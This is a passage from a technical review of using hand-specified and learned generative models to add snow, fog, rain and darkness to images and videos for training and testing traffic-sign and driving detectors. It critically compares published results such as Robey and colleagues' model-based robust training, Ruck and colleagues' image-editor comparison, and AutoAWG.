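*Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of research on cancer images, suggests a partial remedy. Where annotations mark a tumour, developers can add a loss that penalizes changes to that area. Sign datasets already have boxes around the signs, so an engineer could protect the digits in the same way. The loss would have to tolerate some changes, because falling snow also covers parts of the sign.

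Mismatched collections are easy to create by accident. Robey and colleagues made dark and bright collections from GTSRB, a set of real photographs of German traffic signs, by taking images with an average brightness below 40 as dark and those above 170 as bright. But a sign with a large white area is brighter than a blue disc in the same light, so this method probably puts more of the white signs in the bright collection. Sorting each kind of sign separately, or drawing equal numbers of each kind, would be safer.

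### How generator quality and the nuisance space affect the result

Robey and colleagues tested how good a generator has to be. They trained one to raise the contrast of photographed house numbers, saved copies at eight points from step 10 to step 4,000, and used each copy to train classifiers. The copy from step 10 produced random noise, and classifiers trained with it did about as well on high-contrast images as classifiers with ordinary training. Accuracy rose with further training of the generator.

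The experiment supports training the generator properly, but it doesn't show which improvement mattered, because later copies both looked more realistic and preserved the digits better. A generator that produces realistic contrast but changes the digits could still be worse than a cruder one that preserves them.

The nuisance space also needs enough dimensions to produce the full range of snow, but few enough to search. Robey and colleagues found that two dimensions were enough for small images of digits and eight for GTSRB and ImageNet. The evidence for eight is weak, since they also show brightness and contrast models for GTSRB that use only two.

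The limits on each number matter too. Robey and colleagues limited each of the eight numbers in the nuisance code to between −1 and 1, but the generator had trained on codes drawn from a standard normal distribution. A standard normal number falls in that range about 68% of the time, and all eight do so only about 5% of the time, so the limits excluded about 95% of the codes the generator had trained on. If heavy snow corresponds to extreme codes, a classifier would rarely or never train on it. An engineer should generate images well outside the chosen limits before settling on them.

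### Combining and reusing generators

To handle combinations of conditions without photographs of each one, Robey and colleagues trained one generator for each condition and applied one after the other:

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ).

They then trained classifiers on random settings of the combined model and tested them on images with both conditions.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Combined generators |
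|---|---|---|
| House numbers: brighter, higher contrast | 54.9% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet: brighter, lower contrast | 13.6% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet: brighter, snow | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet: brighter, fog | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet: lower contrast, fog | 8.4% | 23.2% |

Every combination improved, but without a comparison to classifiers that used only one of the two generators, the gain from combining them is unknown. Both generators also receive the same δ in the formula, so a given amount of snow always comes with the same brightness. To vary snow and brightness independently, an engineer has to give each generator its own δ, which doubles the number of parameters.

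The ImageNet test images came from applying two of ImageNet-C's effects in sequence, much as the combined model does. But real conditions interact in ways that two separate generators cannot reproduce. For example, fog fades a snowflake 30 metres away far more than one near the lens. When conditions act at different places, an engineer can at least apply them in the order that light meets them, such as snow on a sign, then fog, then dirt on the lens.

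Robey and colleagues also applied generators to datasets that they had not used to train them. The table shows six of their nine tests.

| Generator learned from | Used on | Change | Ordinary training | With the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Japanese characters | Background colour | 47.9% | 89.3% |
| MNIST digits | Pictures of clothing | Background colour | 69.3% | 80.1% |
| MNIST digits | Digits from US mail | Background colour | 89.9% | 93.4% |
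| House numbers | Digits on photographic backgrounds | Loss of colour | 76.1% | 78.3% |
| GTSRB | CURE-TSR | Brightness | 47.6% | 72.4% |
| ImageNet and ImageNet-C | CURE-TSR | Snow | 52.0% | 62.2% |

The brightness model carried over very well from one set of traffic signs to another, but the snow model carried over less well. A generator trained on CURE-TSR's own snow raised accuracy from 52.0% to 74.5%, while the generator borrowed from the other dataset achieved less than half of that gain from the same baseline. The two datasets use different software to create snow, and real snow differs from both. A team that borrows a snow generator can expect some benefit, but needs photographs from its own cameras to measure it.

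### Rare signs

Most photographs of snowy signs will show common signs. A classifier might learn from them to ignore snow on a 60 speed limit sign without learning to ignore it on a rare warning sign. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* that invariances learned on common classes transfer poorly to rare ones.

They used images of 49 kinds of Japanese characters and made some kinds much rarer than others, with 4,828 training images of the most common and only 5 of the rarest. In separate experiments they rotated each image, changed its background brightness, or made its strokes thicker or thinner. They then measured how much a classifier's probabilities changed when they altered a test image x into x′:

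average of KL(probabilities for x ‖ probabilities for x′).

A value of zero means the change has no effect on the output. For all three changes, the values were higher for rarer characters. Showing the rare characters more often during training helped, but the gap remained, because repeating five upright images does not provide rotated ones. In a further test, every class had the same number of original characters, and common classes differed only in having more altered copies of them. The pattern was the same, so the main cause was the lack of variety in the alterations.

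A generator can supply that variety. Zhou and colleagues adapted MUNIT to learn the changes between images within one dataset, without using character labels. They then used the model to alter images of rare characters, keeping each image's label. The model produced varied backgrounds and stroke widths even for the rarest class. Combined with more frequent sampling of rare classes, the method also improved accuracy averaged over classes on GTSRB. They did not attempt rotation this way because they knew of no MUNIT-like network that had learned it, which is another reason to use the formula for tilt.

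Their generator learned from a single dataset, which avoids one of the problems that Cohen and colleagues found. If a team instead trains a generator on separate clear and snowy collections, and the snowy collection contains no rare warning signs, the discriminator can learn to classify any snowy warning sign as fake. Training then pushes the generator to turn warning signs into common signs.

A learned generator doesn't always reproduce the correlations in its training images. Robey reports an experiment with handwritten digits in which every 0 had a red background and every other digit a blue one. A classifier with ordinary training scored 9.8% when all the backgrounds were red, about the share of zeros, so it had apparently learned to call every red image a 0. A generator trained on the same images could put either colour behind any digit, and classifiers that used it scored over 97%.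 The generator was useful because it did not exactly match the training images, in which red appeared only behind zeros. It probably departed from them in this way because changing a background is easier than redrawing a digit. Snow that covers part of a digit is less clearly separate from the digit, so a team should have people check the translated images of each rare sign.

### What newer generators have changed

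Most newer image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. They learn to predict the noise added to real training images, so they need no discriminator and train much more stably than MUNIT. Developers also pretrain them on huge collections of captioned images, so an engineer can ask for wet snow on a road sign in words, without collecting thousands of snowy photographs.

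That largely removes the data problem for common weather, and the images look far more realistic. But the nuisance parameter is now a written instruction and a random starting pattern instead of two or eight numbers, which makes it harder to say which images the nuisance space contains or to search it for the worst one. An instruction such as "heavy snow" also doesn't correspond to a fixed snowfall rate in millimetres per hour.

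There is still no guarantee that labels are preserved, as the altered scenes in Ruck and colleagues' comparison showed. Captioned images show what snowy streets look like in general, but not how a particular street would look in snow.

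## Adding weather with pretrained and physics-guided image generators

An engineer can now add snow to a street photograph by giving it to an image editor and typing "make it a snowy day". The instruction and the random starting pattern serve as δ.

To add snow, the editor generates a whole new picture with the photograph as a guide, instead of painting over the existing pixels. It can therefore also soften the light and cover the roofs with snow, which a simple filter can't do. But it also redraws the road signs, including their digits.

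### Severity, range and version

Ruck and colleagues prompted their image-editing models to add light fog that grows denser with distance. If the operating domain ends at 100 metres of visibility, an engineer can put that limit in the prompt but can't rely on the image matching it. Ruck and colleagues left this kind of control for later work.

An engineer can estimate the density of the fog in an edited picture by measuring contrast. In the fog formula, the contrast between two neighbouring patches at distance d shrinks by a factor of exp(−βd). Suppose lidar shows that a parked car is 50 metres away, and the edit leaves 37% of the contrast between the car and the road. Then β is 0.02 per metre and the visibility is 150 metres. The same fog should leave 14% of the contrast at 100 metres. If the edited picture keeps 40% there, no single visibility describes its fog. Snow on roads and roofs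 has no such formula, so it cannot be checked this way.

The nuisance space has no stated range, so a detector might succeed on a thousand images generated with one instruction and fail on the first image generated with a reworded one.

Many image editors run on a company's servers, and the company can change the model without notice. The same photograph and instruction then produce a different picture, so test results from before and after the change are not comparable. Saving the generated images preserves a test set, but the team can't add to it with the same model after the change. Downloading a model and recording its version and random seed avoids this problem.

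### Prompted editors against image libraries

Ruck and colleagues at the company Advai took their 40 clear-day photographs from ACDC, a set of real driving images that also covers fog, rain, snow and darkness. They made a version of each photograph in all four conditions with two libraries of simple effects, imgaug and Albumentations, and with four generative image editors: Alibaba's Qwen Image Edit Plus, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 and Black Forest Labs' Flux Kontext. They gave all four editors the same instructions to change only the weather or time of day.

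Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the edits. Each received the original and edited pictures side by side, and accepted the edit only if the condition looked real and the rest of the scene was unchanged. With 160 pictures and three judges, each method received about 480 verdicts. The table gives the share that were acceptances. Four entries (rain for Flux and both libraries, and snow for imgaug) are calculated from the published averages and rejection counts.

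| Method | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 98% | 93% | 93% | 96% | 94.8% |
| Google | 92% | 87% | 86% | 96% | 90.2% |
| OpenAI | 92% | 82% | 86% | 84% | 85.8% |
| Flux | 74% | 66% | 93% | 18% | 62.6% |
| imgaug | 62% | 19% | 8% | 16% | 26.3% |
| Albumentations | 64% | 17% | 3% | 13% | 24.2% |
| Real photographs | 99% | 93% | 92% | 100% | 96.1% |

The judges accepted the best editor's pictures 3.6 times as often as the best library's. Fog was the exception, because a pale haze over the whole picture already looks somewhat like light fog. Flux did badly on night scenes because it made many of them almost black.

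Ruck and colleagues then had AI models sort the 1,036 rejections by the reasons the judges had written. OpenAI's and Alibaba's editors tended to fail by altering the scene. Google's editor, the second best, failed more often on appearance, with 58% of its rejections for appearance alone and 36% for altered content alone. Flux also failed mainly on appearance. The trade-off Ruck and colleagues describe between realistic weather and an unchanged scene therefore fits only two of the four editors.

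In one of Alibaba's fog pictures, a black car and a white van had disappeared. The judge found the fog convincing, and since real fog hides things, a person glancing at the picture might not notice the loss. If an engineer keeps the original labels, a detector tested on the picture is marked down for missing two vehicles that aren't there, and one trained on it learns to report vehicles in empty fog.

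Ruck and colleagues also measured realism without judges. CLIP and DINOv3, two pretrained vision networks, turn an image into a list of numbers x. For each condition k, the researchers computed the mean μₖ and covariance Σₖ of these numbers over real photographs, and then the distance

dₖ(x) = √((x − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (x − μₖ)).

The researchers subtracted the same kind of distance, measured to all the bad-weather photographs combined, so that features shared by every street scene would largely cancel. With CLIP, the averages were 47 to 58 for the three best editors, 100 for Flux, 202 for imgaug and 300 for Albumentations. Held-out real photographs averaged 0.2 to 3.2, depending on the condition.

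These distances support ranking editors above libraries, but they are a poor way to filter individual images. Some almost black night scenes from Flux had distances between 92 and 142, while convincing ones from Google and Alibaba had distances between 337 and 406. Bluish pictures without any rain also came out close to real rain. The exact distances deserve little weight because they depend on how the covariance matrix is adjusted. DINOv3 produces 1,024 numbers per image, so with fewer than 1,000 photographs per condition, the matrix has no inverse without an adjustment.

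### Weaknesses in the comparison

No person checked the verdicts, and the judges applied different standards. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.69 between Claude and GPT-4o but only 0.37 and 0.45 between Gemini and the other two. Gemini accepted 44% of the edited pictures, while the others accepted 72% and 76%. It also accepted 99% of the real photographs, more than either of the others, so it may have been better at spotting fakes. By Gemini's verdicts alone, Alibaba's editor scored 85% and each library 1.3%. The ranking of the four editors above the libraries is therefore solid, but the acceptance rates depend heavily on which model is the judge.

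The comparison with real photographs is weaker. Alibaba's rain matched real rain at 93%, but the judges saw each real photograph on its own and decided only whether the weather looked convincing. Edited pictures also had to meet a second requirement, which put them at a disadvantage. But the editing instructions specified visible streaks and wet surfaces, and the judges were told to look for precipitation or wet surfaces. Real rain can be too light to show either, so an editor that exaggerates the weather could do well.

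The judges also looked at whole street scenes, and nobody measured whether they would notice if an edit changed a 120 sign to a 20. A team that edits images for a sign detector should crop every sign before and after the edit and have people compare the crops.

Ruck and colleagues conclude that rule-based libraries are unsuitable for safety-critical tests that need realism. This is convincing for the two libraries they tested, but those are not the best hand-specified models. One judge rejected an Albumentations image because the fog faded near and distant objects about equally, a fault that the fog formula avoids. The comparison did not include distance-based fog, such as Clear2Fog, or rain or snow from a particle simulator.

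### Driving video generators

A detector on a car receives video, and an editor that edits each frame separately may put different snow in each. Driving world models, which are generators trained on driving video, process many frames together. Most of them, such as Wayve's GAIA-2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5, forecast what the car's cameras will record next. NVIDIA's newer Cosmos 3 generates matching video and lidar.

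A forecasting model generates a possible future rather than the same scene in different weather, so it isn't yet a nuisance model. In *Beyond the Camera*, Chowdhury, Rahman and colleagues (2026) adapted Cosmos-Predict2.5 to forecast two seconds of camera, thermal and lidar data in real fog, rain and snow. In one foggy scene, a vehicle in the forecast differed from the real one and changed from one forecast to the next, so the labels of the real video would not fit such a forecast.

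Ning, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RealWeather*, turned the same NVIDIA model into one that changes the weather of an existing video. They had 7,000 short real videos of bad weather and 1,000 of clear weather, but no pairs of the same drive. They made the pairs as follows:

1. An image editor turns the first frame of a real bad-weather video into a clear one. A video generator then spreads the clear look to the other frames, guided by edges, distances and the outlines of objects.
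2. The model learns to turn this artificial clear video back into the real bad-weather video.
3. The model adds weather to real clear videos and learns to recover the originals, so it can now also remove weather.
4. The model removes the weather from real bad-weather videos. The results look more natural than the artificial videos from step 1, and the model uses them to practise adding weather again.

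When the model learns to add weather, its target video is always real, so it can pick up effects that are hard to write down, such as tyre spray, drops on the windscreen and wiper movement. Step 4 matters because the artificial clear videos have soft light without glare, and a model trained only on them sometimes mistook sunlight for precipitation. The full procedure raised an AI judge's average realism score from 4.47 to 4.99 out of 5, which leaves almost no room for this score to show further improvement.

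Ning and colleagues used a reward to keep the scene intact. A segmentation network labels the lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles in the original image and in the output. For each type, the reward is the area labeled in both images divided by the area labeled in either. The average overlap rose from 0.54 to 0.69. Some of the remaining mismatch may come from the segmentation network rather than the generator.

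Real snow covers lane markings, so a reward that compared a clear road with a snowy one would penalize realistic snow. Ning and colleagues avoided this by omitting the weather instruction during this stage, which tends to make the model keep the original weather. The reward therefore doesn't directly check scenes to which the model has added snow. It also leaves out traffic signs. Adding them wouldn't be enough, because a sign's outline stays the same when its digits change, so the reward would have to compare the signs' contents.

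RealWeather users set the severity of the weather with a written instruction, but they can't specify where snow should settle. The model produces about 2.5 frames per second on eight NVIDIA B200 processors, which is fast enough to prepare data in advance. Ning and colleagues didn't test whether its videos improve a detector.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoAWG*, protect important objects by giving the generator something like a colouring book. They extract three kinds of guide from the original video: a map of distances, a rough sketch and a fine line drawing. The distance map covers the whole scene and the sketch covers everything except the sky. The line drawing covers only people, vehicles, traffic lights and traffic signs. Training also penalizes errors on these objects more heavily. With U as the correct value, V as the model's prediction and M as a mask that is 1 on important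 objects and 0 elsewhere, the loss is

‖U − V‖² + α‖M(U − V)‖².

The next table shows why they didn't use the line drawing everywhere. They used CLIP to check whether each frame showed the requested condition, and ran an existing detector for road users and other traffic objects on the altered frames.

| Guides given to the generator | Frames with the requested condition | Detection score (mAP) |
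|---|---|---|
| Distances only | 100% | 52.5 |
| Line drawing of everything | 56% | 65.2 |
| All three guides, everywhere | 54% | 66.7 |
| All three, line drawing only on important objects | 96% | 63.9 |
| The same, with the extra penalty | 95% | 65.9 |

A detailed drawing of the whole scene preserves objects well but often prevents the weather from changing. Restricting the drawing to important objects lets the weather change and reduces detection accuracy only slightly. The table uses α = 1. With α = 2, only 91% of frames showed the requested condition, and detection did not improve.

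AutoAWG's fog and snow come from a few thousand ACDC photographs. Hu and colleagues turned each photograph into a 45-frame clip by slowly zooming in on the road's vanishing point. Snowflakes in these clips grow with the zoom but never fall. Any realistic movement has to come from the general video model that AutoAWG builds on, so a team that needs falling snow should check its motion separately.

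AutoAWG also regenerated the validation videos of nuScenes, a large driving dataset, in normal, rainy and night conditions. An already trained 3D detector, evaluated with the original labels, had an mAP of 35.5 on the original videos, 33.8 on AutoAWG's and 18.2 on those from MagicDrive-V2, an earlier generator. AutoAWG therefore preserves scenes much better than MagicDrive-V2, but on the rainy videos the score still fell from 34.4 to 29.3.

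A drop like this may come from the video generator's compression rather than from the weather or altered objects. The generator compresses every frame before working on it, which loses some detail. In fog, Chowdhury and colleagues' thermal forecasts first looked worse than repeating the last observed frame, but the difference disappeared when the researchers passed the repeated frame through the same compression. Anyone who tests a detector on generated snow should likewise pass the clear video through the generator's compression and use that as the baseline, so that errors caused by compression aren't attributed to snow.

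### Training the baseline for equally long

Adding AutoAWG's videos to the training data raised the 3D detector's score on real nuScenes videos from 35.5 to 37.5. Hu and colleagues don't say whether they trained the detector for as many steps without the generated videos. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed how much training length can affect such comparisons in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*.

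Zeng and colleagues point out that earlier studies usually trained a detector first on generated data and then on real data, and compared it with a detector trained only on the real data for half as many epochs (passes through the data). When they doubled the epochs for the detector with only real data, its score on nuScenes rose from 34.5 to 38.4. Detectors that used data from five earlier generators scored between 35.4 and 38.1, so the benefit of the generated data had become negligible or even negative.

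Some of those five scores probably come from different detectors, because two of them have similar mAP to the others but are about ten points lower on a broader measure. The generators Panacea (37.1) and SubjectDrive (38.1) are more closely comparable, and neither scores higher than the longer training on real data.

Zeng and colleagues' own generator, Dream4Drive, inserts 3D models of vehicles and other objects into real videos. Adding 420 such samples to 28,130 real ones gave a score of 36.1 after normal training and 38.7 after doubled training, but the advantage over real data alone shrank from 1.6 points to 0.3. On larger images, the advantage was 4.6 points after normal training and 1.4 after either doubled or tripled training. Synthetic data can therefore still help in a fair comparison, but much less than an unfair one suggests.

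None of this tested added weather. Most nuScenes videos show ordinary conditions, with some rain and night driving but no fog or snow, so a generator could improve detection in snow without changing this average. The objection is to the missing control, so a team that adds generated snow should also train a second detector on the same scenes without snow, for the same number of steps, and compare both on real snow.

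### Combining formulas with learned parts

Another way to control a generator is to let formulas determine part of its output. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) does this for rain and snow in lidar data. It uses physics to determine which points appear, adding ghost points from raindrops or snowflakes, as the lidar fog simulation does for droplets, and removing points whose returns are too weak for the sensor to detect. A network then learns to predict the intensity of each remaining return, because intensity depends on wet surfaces and other details that the formulas describe poorly.

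The network is a version of CycleGAN, the unpaired translation method that added and removed tumours in brain scans. To limit such inventions, Anand and colleagues penalize differences between its output and the intensity

I = (ρ cos θ / R) exp(−2αR),

where ρ is how well the material reflects, θ is the angle at which the beam meets the surface, R is the distance and α is the loss of light in the rain or snow. The penalty pulls the output towards the formula, while the discriminator pulls it towards real data.

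They set α = 1.45 r^0.64 and fix the precipitation rate r at 30 mm per hour, so α doesn't vary with severity. This gives α = 12.8, but they don't state a unit. If α is a loss per kilometre, 28% of the return from an object at 50 metres remains, compared with 74% under the rain formula of Tremblay and colleagues. If α is in decibels per kilometre, about 74% remains, so the published formula may be missing a conversion. An engineer should check this before reusing the formula.

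Anand and colleagues trained a lidar detector on different mixtures of simulated snow scenes and real ones from Canada, then tested it on real snow. The table gives the detector's score for cars.

| Training frames | Score |
|---|---|
| 2,000 real | 29.6 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 simulated, intensity from physics | 30.4 |
| 2,000 real and 2,000 simulated, intensity from the network | 37.7 |
| 4,000 real | 45.2 |

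The two mixtures have the same number of frames, so the 7.4-point difference comes from the learned intensities. These intensities gave about half the benefit of another 2,000 real frames. Without real frames, the simulated data were nearly useless, with scores of 4.1 and 6.0. The network learned from the same Canadian dataset that supplied the test, so it may have learned the characteristics of that lidar as well as the effects of snow. The researchers didn't train a version without the physics penalty, so the penalty's value is unknown.

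For rain, they had no large labelled set of real scenes and tested on simulated rain, so the gains there don't measure performance in real rain. They also report that their network matched real snow intensities far better than physics alone, with a KL divergence of 0.27 against 10.48. But the network's figure comes from translating real Canadian data into more Canadian data, while the physics figure compares Canadian roads with simulated streets, so the difference also includes the change of scene and sensor.

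For camera video, *AutoWeather4D* uses learned networks before and after the formulas. Networks first split each frame into layers that record the distance, direction, colour, roughness and metallic shine of every surface. Formulas then edit these layers. For rain, they make the road darker and smoother, so that it reflects more, and for snow, they cover surfaces that face upwards. A separate step recalculates the light, treating each street lamp and headlight as its own source, which produces the halos in night fog that the simple fog formula lacks. Finally, a diffusion model adds noise to the rendered video and removes it again to make the result look like camera footage.

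An engineer can thus set the density of the fog or the height of the sun as a number. The last step weakens this control, because it uses a diffusion model, which can alter whatever it redraws. *AutoWeather4D* limits the changes by starting from the rendered video instead of pure noise and by using the video's edges as a guide. Heavy fog still needs careful tuning, since the program has to hide distant objects without losing the structure of the scene. Measuring the contrast again after the last step would be sensible, as with a prompted editor.

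Twelve people compared pairs of videos and preferred those from *AutoWeather4D* 83% of the time, while the next best generator won 67% of its comparisons. Vehicles kept their positions about as well as with NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer2.5, with overlap scores of 0.915 and 0.913. Adding the generated images to the training data slightly improved a network that labels every pixel, from about 49.2% to 49.8% on ACDC's real bad-weather images and from 23.9% to 24.1% on a set of night images. The paper presents these gains as evidence that the scenes stay intact, but doesn't report whether the network without the extra images trained for as long.

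These formulas leave out wet snow on the face of a road sign. To add it, an engineer could ask an image editor for snow on a cropped sign, cut out only the snow, and paste it onto the original photograph. The engineer would choose how much of the sign to cover and where, and the uncovered digits would keep their original pixels. If the snow hides the first digit of a 120, the engineer would know from the chosen position and could drop the image instead of training on a label that nobody could read from it.

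## Training with each kind of model and comparing the results

An engineer can train a classifier the same way with a hand-specified or a learned model of snow, because both models take a clear photograph and a setting and return a snowy photograph. If the rest of the training is the same, any difference in accuracy on real snow comes from the snow models, but the rest is rarely the same in published comparisons.

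### Three ways to choose the settings

The aim is still to choose the weights w that minimize the worst-case loss, max over δ ∈ Δ of ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w), averaged over the training images. This maximum is hard to find because the loss can have many peaks as δ varies, and the peaks move whenever the weights change. Robey and colleagues therefore proposed three approximations. Each processes images in small batches, of 64 in most of their experiments, and adds the loss on the unaltered images to keep the network accurate in clear weather.

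Model-based data augmentation (MDA) draws k random settings for each image instead of searching for settings. It then generates k altered copies with the original label and adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss on the copies and the original.

Model-based robust training (MRT) tries out random settings first:

1. Draw a random setting for each image in the batch, generate the altered images and compute the loss, without changing the weights.
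2. Do this k times and keep the settings that gave the highest loss.
3. Adjust the weights using the images from those settings and the originals.

Model-based adversarial training (MAT) uses gradient search:

1. Start every image at δ = 0, the centre of the nuisance space.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which shows the change of setting that raises the loss fastest.
3. Move δ a small step in that direction. If it leaves Δ, move it back to the nearest allowed setting.
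4. After k steps, generate the image for the final δ and adjust the weights as in MRT.

MAT needs a model differentiable in δ. A neural generator and the fog formula both qualify, but a snow simulator that draws whole flakes may not. MDA and MRT work with any model that can produce an image.

The table gives the work per training image with the values of k that Robey and colleagues normally used.

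| Method | k | Images to generate | Gradient calculations through the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| MRT | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| MAT | 10 | 11 | 10 |

MDA's images don't depend on the classifier, so an engineer can generate them once and reuse them, even with a slow model. The rain simulator of Tremblay and colleagues takes two minutes per image, so it could prepare a dataset for MDA but is too slow to generate the ten new images needed for every step of MRT.

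The published pseudocode for MRT also has a weakness. It adds up the loss over the batch and keeps or discards all 64 settings together, instead of choosing the worst setting for each image. If the losses vary independently and follow a bell curve, the worst of ten settings for a single image lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. The worst of ten batches lies only about 0.2 above it, because hard and easy settings in a batch of 64 largely cancel out. MRT in this form is therefore nearly the same as MDA, which may explain why the two score similarly in most of the experiments below. When Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten rotations and shifts, they chose it for each image separately and gained far more over random settings. An engineer who implements MRT should also choose the worst setting separately for each image.

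Robey and colleagues varied k on photographs of house numbers, training on dark images and testing on bright ones. As k rose from 1 to 20, MRT's accuracy rose from 81.2% to 83.2% and MDA's fell from 81.7% to 80.3%. MAT's accuracy started at 81.9%, dropped to 75.6% with five steps and ended at 79.9%. MRT and MDA are the same procedure when k = 1, so the half-point difference between them there is noise. MRT's two-point gain is modest for twenty times as much searching.

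There is a larger inconsistency between two tables in the same paper. MRT with ten settings scores 82.6% on this task in one table and 70.9% in the other, while MAT's score falls from 75.7% to 52.2%, although the paper describes both tasks as the same change from dark to bright house numbers. Some unreported difference in the set-up evidently affected the scores more than the choice among the three methods did.

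### Learned models on traffic signs and house numbers

Robey and colleagues tested whether a generator trained on mild weather could help prepare a classifier for severe weather. They used CURE-TSR, which includes each condition at five levels of severity, and fitted a generator to unlabelled images at level 0 (clear) and level 2. They then used MRT to train a small classifier on labelled clear images, and compared it with classifiers trained directly on labelled images from both levels. The table gives accuracy at higher levels.

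| Condition | Direct, level 3 | MRT, level 3 | Direct, level 5 | Direct plus norm-bounded attacks, level 5 | MRT, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.5% | 88.0% | 60.9% | 61.8% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 55.2% | 83.9% | 47.5% | 53.4% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 87.9% | 90.5% | 78.8% | 64.9% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 72.7% | 80.7% | 66.9% | 60.5% | 74.8% |

This is good evidence for the learned model, since only its competitors had labels for the level-2 images. In most cases, the advantage was also larger at level 5, where the conditions were least like the training images. A likely reason is that the generator can vary the strength of the effect, while the direct classifiers trained on only one level.

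The comparison does not include a hand-specified model, although two of the four conditions are easy to write as formulas. A program can remove colour by moving each pixel's red, green and blue values towards their average. Haze on a small cropped sign is close to a uniform loss of contrast, because the whole sign is at nearly the same distance from the camera. Either formula could also have varied the strength of the effect.

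In another experiment, the generator learned from unlabelled images of the test condition. The first four rows use real photographs, which the researchers sorted by brightness or contrast.

| Change from training to test | Ordinary training | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, dark to bright | 30.5% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| House numbers, low to high contrast | 55.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
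| German signs, dark to bright | 40.3% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| German signs, low to high contrast | 44.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| CURE-TSR, clear to haze | 57.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, clear to rain | 62.6% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

The gains on real photographs are large, so learned models help with real changes in lighting. MAT's results were inconsistent. It was the best method by 14 points on bright German signs but no better than ordinary training on high-contrast house numbers. In his dissertation, Robey suggests that gradient search explores only the area near its starting point, while random draws cover the whole nuisance space.

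One competing method, ADDA (2017), had the same unlabelled images as the generator. It adapts a trained classifier to a new condition by making the classifier's internal representation of the new images resemble that of the old ones. ADDA scored 60.1% on bright house numbers but only 16.1% on CURE-TSR snow, where ordinary training scored 52.0%. Because ADDA failed on snow, doing far worse than no adaptation, beating it proves little. The comparison again omitted the one-line formula for brightness.

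### AugMix on ImageNet-C

Robey and colleagues included AugMix in their ImageNet-C comparison, although it mixes random hand-specified operations and isn't aimed at any particular condition. They fitted a generator to each effect using ten ImageNet classes, then trained and tested ResNet50 classifiers on 50 other classes.

| Test effect | Ordinary training | AugMix | MDA with learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
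| Snow | 20.9% | 1.10% | 31.1% |
| Contrast | 41.1% | 0.72% | 50.0% |
| Brightness | 26.9% | 0.56% | 53.0% |
| Fog | 8.7% | 29.1% | 24.6% |
| Frost | 16.3% | 29.5% | 36.0% |

On snow, contrast and brightness, AugMix scored well below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes. Its top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's top five, was also below the 10% expected from guessing, at 8.3% on snow, 6.76% on contrast and 5.20% on brightness.

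A network that has learned nothing scores about 2%. A network scores much lower only if it systematically picks wrong classes, which can happen when the network and the test number the classes differently. These three scores are almost certainly errors, so they cannot count against hand-specified models. The two remaining comparisons are fog, where AugMix won by 4.5 points, and frost, where the learned model won by 6.5.

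The dissertation doesn't settle the matter. Its chapter on this work has no ImageNet-C table, names only ordinary training and norm-bounded adversarial training as baselines, and neither corrects nor repeats the AugMix scores.

Unlike the paper, the chapter uses the same methods to train with hand-specified and learned models of similar effects. One effect erases part of a house-number photograph. With a learned model of erasing, the best accuracy was 62.0%, compared with 57.0% for ordinary training. With a hand-specified model, it was 65.3%, compared with 50.3%. The tests must have differed, since ordinary training scored differently on them, so the gains of 5 and 15 points aren't strictly comparable. They do fit the expectation that a hand-specified model works better than a learned one when the effect can be written as a formula.

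### Using the altered images directly

An engineer who has labelled images of a condition can train on them without a nuisance model. Wong and Kolter compared this with their learned model, first on CIFAR-10 with 12 synthetic effects at the highest severity. They also tested the three extra effects, which no method had trained on. The last column gives results on the worst image that a gradient search found in the learned set within a radius of 10.2, which covers three quarters of the real pairs.

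| Training | Clean | 12 effects | 3 new effects | Worst image in learned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 10.1% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% | 16.8% |
| Altered images directly | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 17.8% |
| Learned model, random settings | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 43.4% |
| Learned model, worst settings | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 55.6% |

Training with the learned model beat direct training by about three points on the 12 effects and nearly five on the new ones. Wong and Kolter tuned the learning rate for direct training and used the same rate for the other methods, so the result isn't due to a poorly tuned baseline. The generator can blend and vary the effects, whereas direct training used only one fixed copy of each image for each effect. Training the generator took 22 hours on one graphics card, and training the classifier on the worst settings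 took another 28.

This comparison, too, puts AugMix at a disadvantage. Wong and Kolter point out that it had no access to altered images, and that their scores for it were lower than the published ones, a problem other users of the official code had also reported. Even so, AugMix gained almost 15 points over ordinary training on the three new effects.

The paper's text overstates one difference by comparing the learned model's 66% at a radius of 3.9 with direct training's 17.8% at a radius of 10.2. At 3.9, direct training scored 37.2%.

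The lighting experiment used the photographs of real scenes under 25 lightings. The task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. The table gives the percentage of pixels labeled correctly on real photographs and under the worst lighting that a search found in the learned set at each of two radii.

| Training | Real lightings | Worst, radius 7.35 | Worst, radius 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
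| One fixed lighting | 37.2% | 26.3% | 14.9% |
| All real lightings directly | 45.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
| Learned model, random settings | 41.5% | 35.5% | 24.7% |
| Learned model, worst settings | 41.7% | 39.4% | 35.4% |

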